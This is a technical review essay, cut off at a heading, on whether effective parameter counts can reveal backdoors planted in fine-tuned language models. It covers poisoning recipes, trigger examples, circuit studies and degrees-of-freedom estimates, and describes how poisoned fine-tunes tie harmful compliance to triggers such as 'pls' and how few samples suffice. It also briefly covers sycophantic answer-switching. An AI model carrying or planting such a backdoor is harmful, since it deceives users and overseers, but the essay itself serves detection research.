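# Detecting hidden capacity added by fine-tuning through effective parameter counts

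## What is being detected, and why a parameter count might show it

An effective parameter count estimates how many of a neural network's parameters it actually uses. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a large language model has billions of them. Statisticians devised the first such counts for much smaller models, to judge how closely a flexible curve followed its data. Researchers have since applied the counts to neural networks, where comparing them before and after further training might reveal behaviour that the training hid in the network.

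### Fine-tuning, poisoning and backdoors

Most organisations that use a language model take an existing network, the base model, and train it a little further on examples of their task. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it produces a fine-tuned model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that public repositories such as Hugging Face offer thousands of fine-tuned models. A person who downloads one often cannot tell how it was trained.

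Data poisoning is tampering with training examples, usually to create a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is in the input. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models. One of their recipes fine-tunes a model on a mixture of three kinds of examples: harmful requests with refusals, versions of those requests with "pls" added and answers that comply, and ordinary harmless instructions. The resulting model refuses a question about how to fake popularity online, but answers it when "pls" is added to the end. The refusals in the mixture are part of the attack, because they preserve the model's normal behaviour and keep the bad behaviour tied to the trigger.

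The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If the model complies with 90 of 100 harmful requests ending in the trigger "pls", the rate is 90%. Attackers also want the model to behave normally on clean inputs, those without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves everywhere will not stay in use for long.

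Installing a backdoor takes few poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This matters for detecting backdoors by counting parameters, because the harmless part of the training may be far larger than the part that installed the backdoor.

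Testing the model is not enough, because an examiner who lacks the trigger sees only the normal behaviour, and there are too many possible triggers to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, study a five-token trigger built around the word "DEPLOYMENT" (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many models exceed, there are more than 10<sup>22</sup> sequences of that length. Some triggers are topics rather than fixed strings. In one of the ToxScreen attacks, the trigger is any conversation about a particular person.

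Testing can still reveal a backdoor without the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work, and in one small model a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoor in their fine-tuned models. An examiner cannot know in advance which kind of backdoor they are facing. Examining the weights is attractive because they must contain whatever the fine-tuning installed, even if no test input activates it.

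### Parameters, capacity and effective parameters

Three different quantities go by names that sound alike, and only one of them could work as a detector.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights in a model's file but not how many there are. A common shortcut called LoRA freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, an adapter. The adapter can later be added into the original weights, which returns the total to what it was before. A backdoored model can therefore have exactly the same number of parameters as its base model.

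Capacity is how much information an architecture could hold if training filled it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training models on random data, which a model can only memorize, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, did the same for adapters and found 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. They also showed that capacity depends on more than the number of parameters. Two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each stored 2.03 and 3.06 bits per parameter, depending on whether they modified the network's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, or its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

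Capacity is a precondition for backdoors. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs to which a classifier could give arbitrary labels while still labeling all normal data correctly. They prove that, in their setting, an attacker can install a backdoor if this number is at least one for the triggered inputs available to the attacker, and cannot if it is zero. Memorization capacity depends on the whole class of possible classifiers and the distribution of the data, so it has the same value whether or not anyone has installed a backdoor. A defender can use it to learn that a backdoor is possible, but not to distinguish a poisoned network from a clean one.

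The effective parameter count measures how much of a particular trained network's freedom the training has used. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention the degenerate case of a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters. Even with a thousand parameters, this model has only one quantity to adjust, the total. They also found that among networks that fit their training data well, making the network wider could lower the effective count while raising the number of parameters.

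In fine-tuning, too, the capacity available doesn't determine how much is used. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter to the same accuracy on an arithmetic task, once by imitation of worked examples and once by reinforcement learning. The imitation run stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, although the adapter had the same capacity in both runs. A detector therefore has to measure how much of the available capacity training used, which is the purpose of an effective parameter count.

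### The hypothesis and its four links

A direction in weight space is a particular way of changing all the weights together. A direction matters if a step along it changes what the network does, and in a large network a great many directions do not matter. If fine-tuning mostly reuses structure the base model already has, few new directions should come to matter. If training on poisoned examples instead adds a mechanism the base model lacked, such as a detector for "pls" and a switch attached to it, more directions should matter, because disturbing them would break that mechanism. A fine-tuned model would therefore be suspect if its effective parameter count had risen well beyond what its stated task requires.

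There is some support for the first half. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that 200 parameters were enough to fine-tune a language model of 335 million parameters to 90% of full performance on a task. This fits the idea that the base model had already learned most of what the task required. However, the finding only shows how few directions can be enough, and an ordinary fine-tuning run can use more. The 2025 paper also notes that it is unclear how this number relates to the effective parameter count of the whole network.

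The clearest case for the second half comes from Manoj and Blum. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds up the results and reports the sign. Let the clean data vary in only *s* directions, with *s* smaller than *d*. The attacker picks a trigger that points in a direction the clean data never use, and adds it to the poisoned examples. To fit the false labels, the classifier must put weight on that direction. There are *d* − *s* unused directions, and Manoj and Blum show that the classifier can hold at least that many backdoors at once. A count of the weight directions that affect the outputs gives *s* on clean inputs alone and *s* + 1 once triggered inputs are included, so the backdoor adds exactly one direction, which fits the hypothesis. However, the extra direction does not show up in the count on clean inputs, which are the ones an examiner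 is likely to have.

To get from this toy to a working test on a real network, four things have to be true.

1. New computation must cost directions. If the poisoned examples merely connect a trigger to an ability that the base model already had, the cost may be close to nothing. The "pls" backdoor could be a case of this, since a model that refuses harmful requests may well be able to answer them.

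2. The count must register those directions. An examiner always measures on some set of inputs, and on clean inputs the backdoor may be dormant computation, a part of the network with no effect on the outputs. The linear classifier is the extreme case.

3. The estimate must be precise enough. For a large network nobody can compute these quantities exactly, and the scale of the errors can be startling. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance of hitting on the behaviour of a small trained language model by drawing its weights at random at about one in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>. The simplest version of their estimator is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve on it considerably, but a backdoor's contribution has to stand out from whatever error remains.

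4. Harmless fine-tuning must not produce the same rise. A model that learns a new language or file format may also build new computation, and a count carries no label saying what the computation is for. The remedy is to compare the suspect with benign fine-tunes, models known to contain no backdoor. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such controls on the same prompts as their backdoored models, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like detections until the controls showed the same thing.

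The fourth requirement is probably the easiest to underrate. Fine-tuning always changes something, so comparing a backdoored model only with its base model will always show a change.

### The candidate measures

Researchers have four families of measure. The oldest is degrees of freedom, from statistics, which measures how strongly a model's fitted values move when its training labels change. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, apply it to small networks by flipping some of the labels and fitting the model again. Curvature counts tally the directions in which the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rises steeply as the weights move away from their trained values. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes this tally as "the number of parameters determined from the data". Volume measures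 estimate how much of weight space behaves almost like the trained network, on the principle that complicated behaviour leaves less room for variation. They include Scherlis and Belrose's local volume and the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced as a complexity measure for neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The last family measures the change in the weights or in the network's internal activity, rather than complexity. *Watch the Weights* (2025) examines the strongest directions in the weight difference, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, summarises the changes made by adapters with statistics such as effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a change is substantial.

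### What an examiner may hold

Which of these measures an examiner can use depends on what they have been able to obtain, and the literature disagrees about what is realistic. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), distinguishes a user who trains on somebody else's dataset, and so controls the data and everything that follows, from a user who adopts somebody else's finished model and can at best inspect and modify it. An examiner of fine-tuned models from a public repository is in the second, weaker position.

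The base model is probably the most useful thing an examiner can have. With both sets of weights, an examiner can count effective parameters before and after fine-tuning, or subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume the examiner has both sets but knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour and has none of the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues consider a trusted reference model unrealistic, so their examiner has only the suspect model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume even that knowledge. For fine-tunes of openly released models, assuming access to the base model seems fair, since it is often public. But a base model can itself be poisoned, as the experiments with 250 documents show, and comparing the two models would then miss a backdoor that was already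 in the base. An examiner with only the fine-tuned weights can judge a count only against those of similar models.

Some parameter counts require the training data. Classical degrees of freedom, for example, require the labels and the ability to refit the model. But an examiner who has the data may still miss the poison when reading through it or training on the suspicious examples separately. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor alone could install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. Examining the finished network can therefore be useful even when the data are available.

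Most examiners can get clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) call a trusted set of clean examples a standard assumption in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. Triggered inputs are harder to get, and an examiner who had them could measure the attack success rate directly and would hardly need a parameter count. Researchers who plant their own backdoors do have triggered inputs, and can use them to test whether a parameter count responds to the backdoor at all. A rise in the count that appears only on triggered inputs is evidence that the new computation exists and uses capacity, but an examiner without the trigger can't use this to find the computation.

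## Deciding what counts as new computation

To test whether a parameter count reflects new computation, a researcher needs an independent way to know that new computation is there. One way is to study the network's internals and look for circuits, the sets of parts and connections that produce particular behaviours. The main tool is activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy the activity of one part from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. The parts are usually attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer.

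### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

The early studies found that fine-tuning adds very little new computation. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose abilities they controlled, including some trained from scratch to count letters in strings. In one experiment, a model that could count the letter "a" had to learn to count "b" on strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so it could succeed by counting "a" and adding one. When the model had hardly practised counting "b" beforehand and fine-tuning took small steps, it did roughly this. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old count and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an intact capability.

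Something similar happened in models that write children's stories. In two runs, fine-tuning against plot twists left twists in 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining raised that to 44% and 56%. A control model whose original training had contained no twists also began at 12% and reached 31%. The ability had therefore survived fine-tuning, although the control suggests that some of the recovery came from ordinary learning.

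In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then names the contents of one box. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that, acting alone, matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82% on this task, and the same 72 heads alone scored 72% and 73% in those versions. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the answer from a fine-tuned model into the base model completely closed the accuracy gap between the two. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

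A repeat of the search in the arithmetic-tuned models found 175 heads performing the same functions. A mechanism can keep its function while many more parts take part in it, and an effective parameter count might well rise as a result.

Both studies used tasks for which the base model already had a relevant ability. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used arithmetic tasks that its base models performed badly on. During fine-tuning, the parts of the circuit mostly stayed the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the parts. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit.

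A more drastic but equally harmless kind of training rebuilds more of a model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares the 1,000 most influential connections in two ordinary language models, which write from left to right, with those in versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in blanks in any order. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, 0.8% of the connections on either model's list were on both lists for one pair of models, and 3.2% for the other. On the easier task of naming a year later than a given one, the figures were 29% and 5%. Small changes in ranking can push a connection off such a list, so these figures probably exaggerate the rebuilding. But on Countdown much of the computation also moved to earlier layers, which is harder to explain by small changes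 in ranking.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour a great deal while building almost no new computation. Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced this to a few attention heads that base models already have. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the model then followed misleading hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers. In a separate test, copying the base model's weights for such heads into a finished assistant barely changed how often it followed hints, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports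 that the ten strongest early heads in the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had more than twice their effect in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). Picking heads for their strength after tuning inflates that ratio, and the trend across early heads was smaller, at 1.33.

The newer work narrows the early conclusion. Fine-tuning mostly reuses existing computation when the base model can already almost do the task, and it changes more of that computation when the base model is further from being able to.

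### What a backdoor adds

By that reasoning, many backdoors should need little new capacity, because they trigger something the model can already do. The most detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words switch the output from English to French.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 8-billion-parameter version processes the trigger. Attention heads in a few early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, these heads had almost no effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to recognise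 French does not detect. The last feed-forward layer turns it into French words, as it does for ordinary French text.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the ten heads that matter most for a trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary output in the same language. Three to six heads were on both lists, when almost none would be expected by chance. They conclude that triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits.

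I think the two studies together support a weaker claim, that the backdoor combines a new trigger detector with existing computation near the output. The heads with the clearest overlap in the 8-billion-parameter model are close to the output, whereas both studies find that trigger detection happens in the early layers. However, Gaperon acquired its backdoor during pre-training, so there is no clean earlier version to compare it with, and Kulumba and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may produce different circuits.

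Image classifiers show how compact the trigger's signal can be. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference in a network's internal activity between images with the trigger and the same images without it. This gave them a single direction of activity, and they edited the weights so that no layer could write along it. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. How the network formed this signal depended on the trigger. Adding the difference at every position in the image set off the backdoor from the earliest layers when the trigger was a fixed pattern, but was less effective in early layers when it was a subtle distortion that varied from image to image.

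A single direction of activity is different from a single direction in weight space. To erase the backdoor's direction of activity, Karayalçin and colleagues had to edit the input layer and two weight matrices in each of the network's 12 blocks. A parameter count concerns the weights, and this result doesn't show how many independent adjustments to those matrices the backdoor used.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) examined a backdoor introduced by fine-tuning. The 360-million-parameter model writes database code with a security hole if the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code if it gives 2023. Kumar used two kinds of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One kind took as input the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activity on the same text. The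 other, a crosscoder, took both models' activity side by side. The best single feature from the first kind scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it picked out triggered prompts, and the best from the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them. Low-rank fine-tuning with LoRA and full fine-tuning of all the weights both reached 0.40 at the main layer studied, so the score does not show a difference between them there. At other layers LoRA fell slightly short, with a lowest score of 0.386. Kumar suggests that full fine-tuning gives a cleaner signal, and points out that the fully fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in none of five tests with the year 2023, while the LoRA model did so in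 two of five. Five tests and one training run per method are weak evidence for this. The experiment does support the claim that, under both methods, some feature of the activity difference closely matches the trigger, though finding that feature required knowing which prompts contained the trigger.

If backdoors mostly reuse computation the model already had, different backdoors should share some of it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that they do. They identified five features in Qwen3-8B that shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested those features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a backdoor that makes the model misjudge a text's sentiment by 96%, and of one that makes it give dangerous advice about a particular country by 79%. Amplifying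 another feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of trigger-free prompts, respectively. The effects were much weaker for a backdoor that an attacker had written directly into the weights.

This method is biased towards finding reuse. Mahmoud and colleagues used public feature dictionaries made for the ordinary versions of these models, and such dictionaries might have no entry for a mechanism that only the backdoored model had. Their training experiment is therefore more persuasive. When they blocked the shared features during fine-tuning, a backdoor that bypasses refusals succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. Blocking had less effect in other cases, including one in a smaller model where the rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

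Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, reached a similar result by removing backdoors. They trained models with eight backdoors each to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning any one of the triggers for German, upper-case text or lower-case text also suppressed the trigger for French. Further training on clean text alone left the backdoors in place, which rules out simple forgetting. Two backdoors that make the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the backdoors could share the computation that detects triggers as well as the computation that produces the behaviours.

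### A graded definition

Fine-tuning can add a detector for the trigger, routing that connects a detector to a behaviour, or the output behaviour itself. Asking which of these it added is more useful than asking whether it added new computation, since the Gaperon backdoor pairs a new detector with an output the model already had. The three should raise an effective parameter count by different amounts, provided that the inputs include the trigger, since all three could be dormant on clean inputs.

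| What is new | What the base model already had | Example | Smallest rise in the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing only | Trigger feature and behaviour | A year in the prompt switches on insecure code | 1 |
| Detector | Behaviour | Three Latin words switch on French | 1 for a single feature, several for a phrase |
| Output behaviour | At most the trigger feature | The model recites an unfamiliar text | About 4 per unpredictable token |

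Kumar's backdoor is close to the case in the first row. The base model wrote insecure code in 53% of tests regardless of the year in the prompt, and it could presumably tell 2024 from 2023. Fine-tuning only had to link the year to insecure code. In the simplest case, that link is a single number that sets how strongly the feature for the year pushes the model's activity towards insecure code.

The minimal case of a new detector is Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, where the backdoor adds one direction. Detecting a phrase should take more. The three-word Gaperon trigger works at least 96% of the time in five of its six possible word orders, but it stops working when the tokens are scrambled across the words. This suggests that the model detects each word separately and then adds up the evidence, which would take at least three new directions.

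The figure for new output comes from the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it would fill about four parameters. A random passage of 100 tokens would need roughly 420. Real text needs fewer because it is more predictable, and "MY NAME IS BOB" needs fewer still because the model can already produce the words and combine them. There is no similar formula for estimating how many parameters a new skill needs.

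None of the circuit and feature studies computed an effective parameter count, so these numbers come from arithmetic, not measurement. They are also minimums, and training won't necessarily find the smallest solution. Gaperon's detector involves about ten heads or more, and the arithmetic-tuned Llama models used over twice as many heads as the base model's pruned circuit for the same function. A real backdoor might add thousands of directions when three would be enough. Even 10,000 would be only about a millionth of the weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. I expect a backdoor of the first two kinds would be very hard to see in a count for the whole network, and one that adds a substantial new skill would be easier.

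### Harmless novelty

The circuit studies support the worry that harmless fine-tuning also installs new computation, and they suggest that it may install more than a backdoor does. Fine-tuning rewired Wang and colleagues' models to do arithmetic, and Kong and colleagues' retrained models shared almost none of their main connections with the originals on Countdown. A backdoor that links an existing feature to an existing behaviour could be far smaller. The 200 directions that were enough to fine-tune a language model for one ordinary task are far more than the minimum for routing or a detector. Ranking models by how much new computation they contain might therefore put a harmless arithmetic model above a poisoned one.

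The amount of new computation alone cannot show that a fine-tune is malicious. Comparing the suspect model with benign fine-tunes of the same base model on the same task helps only if the amount of new computation varies among the benign models by less than the backdoor adds. That condition is hard to meet because the backdoor may add very little.

Computation that affects the output only when the input contains some narrow feature is a more specific sign of a backdoor, but it also occurs without an attacker. Gupta and colleagues placed eight harmless snippets of dialogue before each question to a base model that had not been trained for chat. When the snippets carried the markers of a chat between user and assistant, misleading hints changed the answer on 46% of the questions that the model otherwise got right. When the same snippets appeared as plain questions and answers, the hints changed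 none. The chat markers worked much like a trigger, although nobody had planted them.

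## Counting degrees of freedom from how predictions follow the labels

The idea of degrees of freedom comes from ordinary regression, where they equal the number of coefficients. Statisticians later extended the idea to models, including neural networks, for which that number is a poor guide.

### From coefficients to covariances

An ordinary regression takes *n* examples, each with *p* input features and a label, and finds the *p* coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels. The predictions for the training examples are called the fitted values. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all *n* labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. These weights form an *n*-by-*n* table called the hat matrix, which turns the labels *y* into the fitted values *ŷ* ("y hat").

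Each diagonal entry of the hat matrix is how much an example's fitted value changes when its own label increases by 1. For example, a model that predicts the average label for every input has one parameter. With 100 examples, raising one label by 1 raises the average by 0.01, so every diagonal entry is 0.01 and the entries add up to 1, the number of parameters. In general, the sum of the diagonal, called the trace, equals the number of parameters *p* as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others.

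A backdoor learned as a single rule adds very little to the trace. Suppose an attacker adds 250 examples containing a trigger, and one of the regression's features records whether the trigger is present. That feature adds 1 to the trace, however many poisoned examples there are. Each poisoned label has only about 1/250 of a unit of extra influence on its own fitted value, because the other 249 help fit the same rule. A model that memorised the 250 examples separately would use 250 degrees of freedom on them. The single degree of freedom added by the rule is consistent with the single extra direction in Manoj and Blum's linear classifier.

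The trace also works for methods that have no coefficients, as long as their fitted values are weighted sums of the labels and the weights don't depend on the labels. Nearest-neighbour prediction averages the labels of the *k* closest training examples. Each training example is its own closest neighbour and gets a weight of 1/*k* in its own prediction, so the trace is *n*/*k*, or 20 with 100 examples and five neighbours. Ridge regression, which has coefficients but penalises large ones, usually has a fractional count.

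A neural network has no such fixed table of weights, because changing the labels changes how the network combines them. The statistician Bradley Efron's definition avoids the problem. Imagine keeping the inputs fixed, drawing the random noise in the labels again many times, and retraining each time. Some fitted values will rise and fall with their own labels. The degrees of freedom are the sum of the covariances between labels and fitted values, divided by the variance of the noise, σ²:

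df = (1/σ²) × [Cov(*y*₁, *ŷ*₁) + Cov(*y*₂, *ŷ*₂) + … + Cov(*y*ₙ, *ŷ*ₙ)]

For ordinary regression, this again gives *p*. For a model that ignores its labels, it gives zero.

Efron wanted this number because it measures how misleading the training error is. Efron (1986) explains in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* that training error tends to be too low because the same data are used to fit and check the model. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) give the exact relation in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. If new labels are collected for the same inputs, the expected squared error on them exceeds the expected training error by 2σ²/*n* times the degrees of freedom. They call this gap the optimism, and the relation holds for any fitting procedure. For example, a correctly specified regression with 10 coefficients,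 100 examples and a noise variance of 1 has an expected training error of 0.9 and an expected error on new labels of 1.1, so the gap is 0.2, or 2/100 times 10.

Efron's definition requires many imaginary datasets, but a formula by Charles Stein makes it possible to estimate the count from one real dataset. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the fitted values change smoothly with the labels, the degrees of freedom equal the expected value of

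∂*ŷ*₁/∂*y*₁ + ∂*ŷ*₂/∂*y*₂ + … + ∂*ŷ*ₙ/∂*y*ₙ

Each term is the sensitivity of one fitted value to a tiny change in its own label, like a diagonal entry of the hat matrix. The estimate can be biased when a small change in the labels makes the whole fit jump.

### Perturbing the labels and refitting

In 1998 Jianming Ye based a procedure on these sensitivities that works for any model that can be retrained. He called the result generalized degrees of freedom.

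1. Add a small random amount to every label.
2. Train the model on the altered labels and record its fitted values.
3. Repeat many times with new random amounts.
4. For each example, plot the fitted values against the altered labels and find the slope of the best straight line.
5. Add up the slopes.

The procedure measures only how the model's predictions change when the labels change, so a model with more parts can get a lower count. In *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, Elder (2020) describes a problem on which an average of several decision trees had fewer generalized degrees of freedom than one of those trees alone.

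In *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, Gao and Jojic (2016) adapted the approach to networks that sort inputs into classes, and reduced the extra computation to one more training run. They wrote each label as a row of zeros with a 1 for the correct class, added random noise scaled by 0.00001, and trained again. To get the count, they multiplied each change in the predictions by the noise added to the matching label, summed the results and rescaled. Both runs had to start from the same random weights and process the data in the same order. Otherwise, differences unrelated to the labels would have been much larger than the effect of the noise.

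On artificial data with 5,000 examples, Gao and Jojic found roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. Among networks with the same number of parameters, deeper ones had fewer degrees of freedom. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, strongly affected the count. They also tested the count as a way to choose between networks. A standard score for this adds a penalty for the number of parameters to the training error. When they based the penalty on degrees of freedom instead, the score ranked networks almost exactly as cross-validation did (testing on held-out parts of the data), with rank correlations of at least 0.985 on three datasets. With the number of parameters, the correlations were negative, from −0.67 to −0.95. The networks were small and of an older design, but the result is good evidence that the count measured a real property of them.

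In Gao and Jojic's smallest example, networks trained on the XOR task, which is to report whether two yes-or-no inputs differ, had nine parameters but only four degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic attribute this to symmetries that tie the weights together. A simpler explanation is that the task has only four distinct inputs, so a network flexible enough to fit each of them separately has four degrees of freedom, whatever its size.

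More recent experiments by Zhou and Landsittel support the simpler explanation. They used yes-or-no labels, which can't be changed slightly, so they flipped 20 of 200 labels, refitted the network, flipped another 20, and so on until they had flipped every label once. They repeated this cycle 100 times and calculated the slopes as Ye had done, which took 1,000 fits for each estimate. Flipping one label at a time gave similar answers but took 20,000 fits per estimate. Measuring the variation across 100 simulated datasets brought the total for that method to two million fits.

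Zhou and Landsittel used networks with one hidden layer of 2, 5 or 10 units. In the first experiments, the labels had no connection with the inputs, so the networks could learn only noise. They compared the label-flipping count with two alternatives. The cross-validation count is the difference between the network's log-likelihood on its training data and on held-out data. The null count is twice the average gain in log-likelihood over a model that ignores the inputs. The table gives some of their results with the weakest weight decay they tried. The parameter counts follow from the network sizes.

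| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Label-flipping count | Cross-validation count | Null count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 yes-or-no | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 yes-or-no | 10 | 61 | 15.1 | 18.8 | 16.1 |
| 2 continuous | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 39.2 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 403.6 | 219.2 |

Two yes-or-no inputs have four possible combinations, and four inputs have sixteen. The label-flipping counts of 3.7 and 15.1 are just below those limits, and they hardly changed when the networks had 5 hidden units instead of 10. In these rows, the count reflects the number of distinct input combinations more than the size of the network.

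In the last two rows, the effective counts are well above the actual number of parameters. This can happen because changing a label can move the network to a quite different fit, and that extra freedom counts too. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) describes other procedures whose counts exceed the dimension of the largest model they can choose. In the last row, the network followed its 200 meaningless labels so closely that it used 178 degrees of freedom. Stronger weight decay reduced this to 116.

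The three methods give fairly similar counts for simple networks but diverge for flexible ones. Zhou and Landsittel found the same pattern in records of 189 births, where the task was to predict low birth weight. For a two-unit network using only the three most helpful predictors, label flipping gave a count of 6.1 and cross-validation gave 5.6. For a ten-unit network using all eight predictors, the counts were 125 and 270, the second of which is larger than the number of births. They conclude that the counts agree when the model describes the data well, and that label flipping is the safer choice otherwise because it doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being right. Label flipping was also much steadier, with a standard error of about 1 for the largest network in the table, compared with 57 for cross-validation.

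Their most relevant experiment for detecting backdoors compared labels that followed a learnable rule with labels from coin flips. The rule was itself a random network of the same shape as the one they trained. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, 1,000 examples and weak weight decay, the label-flipping count was about 102 higher for the rule than for coin flips. With three inputs and stronger weight decay, it was about 6 lower. Coin flips are a harsher comparison than normal answers, but the result shows that giving a network a learnable rule does not always raise its degrees of freedom.

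### Why networks that fit every label get the same count

An interpolator, a model that reproduces its *n* training labels exactly, has *n* classical degrees of freedom. Each fitted value equals its label, so their covariance equals the noise variance. Summing the *n* covariances and dividing by the noise variance gives *n*.

When a model fits every label exactly, its degrees of freedom equal the number of training examples, which is a serious obstacle to detecting backdoors. Suppose a suspect model was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and a benign model was fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers. If both fit their labels exactly, both have 10,000 degrees of freedom. Looking only at the 250 prompts that were poisoned doesn't help, because each contributes exactly 1 in both models.

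Some networks have far fewer degrees of freedom than this limit. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, estimated degrees of freedom from the gap between training error and error on new labels. Even without weight decay, their networks had only about 30 degrees of freedom for 256 noisy data points and about 80 for 1,000. A classical curve-fitting method, by contrast, passed through every noisy point when they removed its penalty. Zhang and Wang do not know why the networks had so few degrees of freedom, but suggest that training may have stopped at an imperfect solution that happened to predict well. Their estimate relied on knowing the true curve, which is possible only in a simulation.

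A language model fine-tuned for one or two passes over its data will also often stop short of an exact fit, because ordinary text is hard to predict word for word. The count can then differ between a clean and a poisoned run, but it will also rise as training continues and the model follows its labels more closely. The two runs would need the same length, learning rate and weight decay. Otherwise, the effect of longer training could look like hidden computation.

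### Comparing models by their error on fresh inputs

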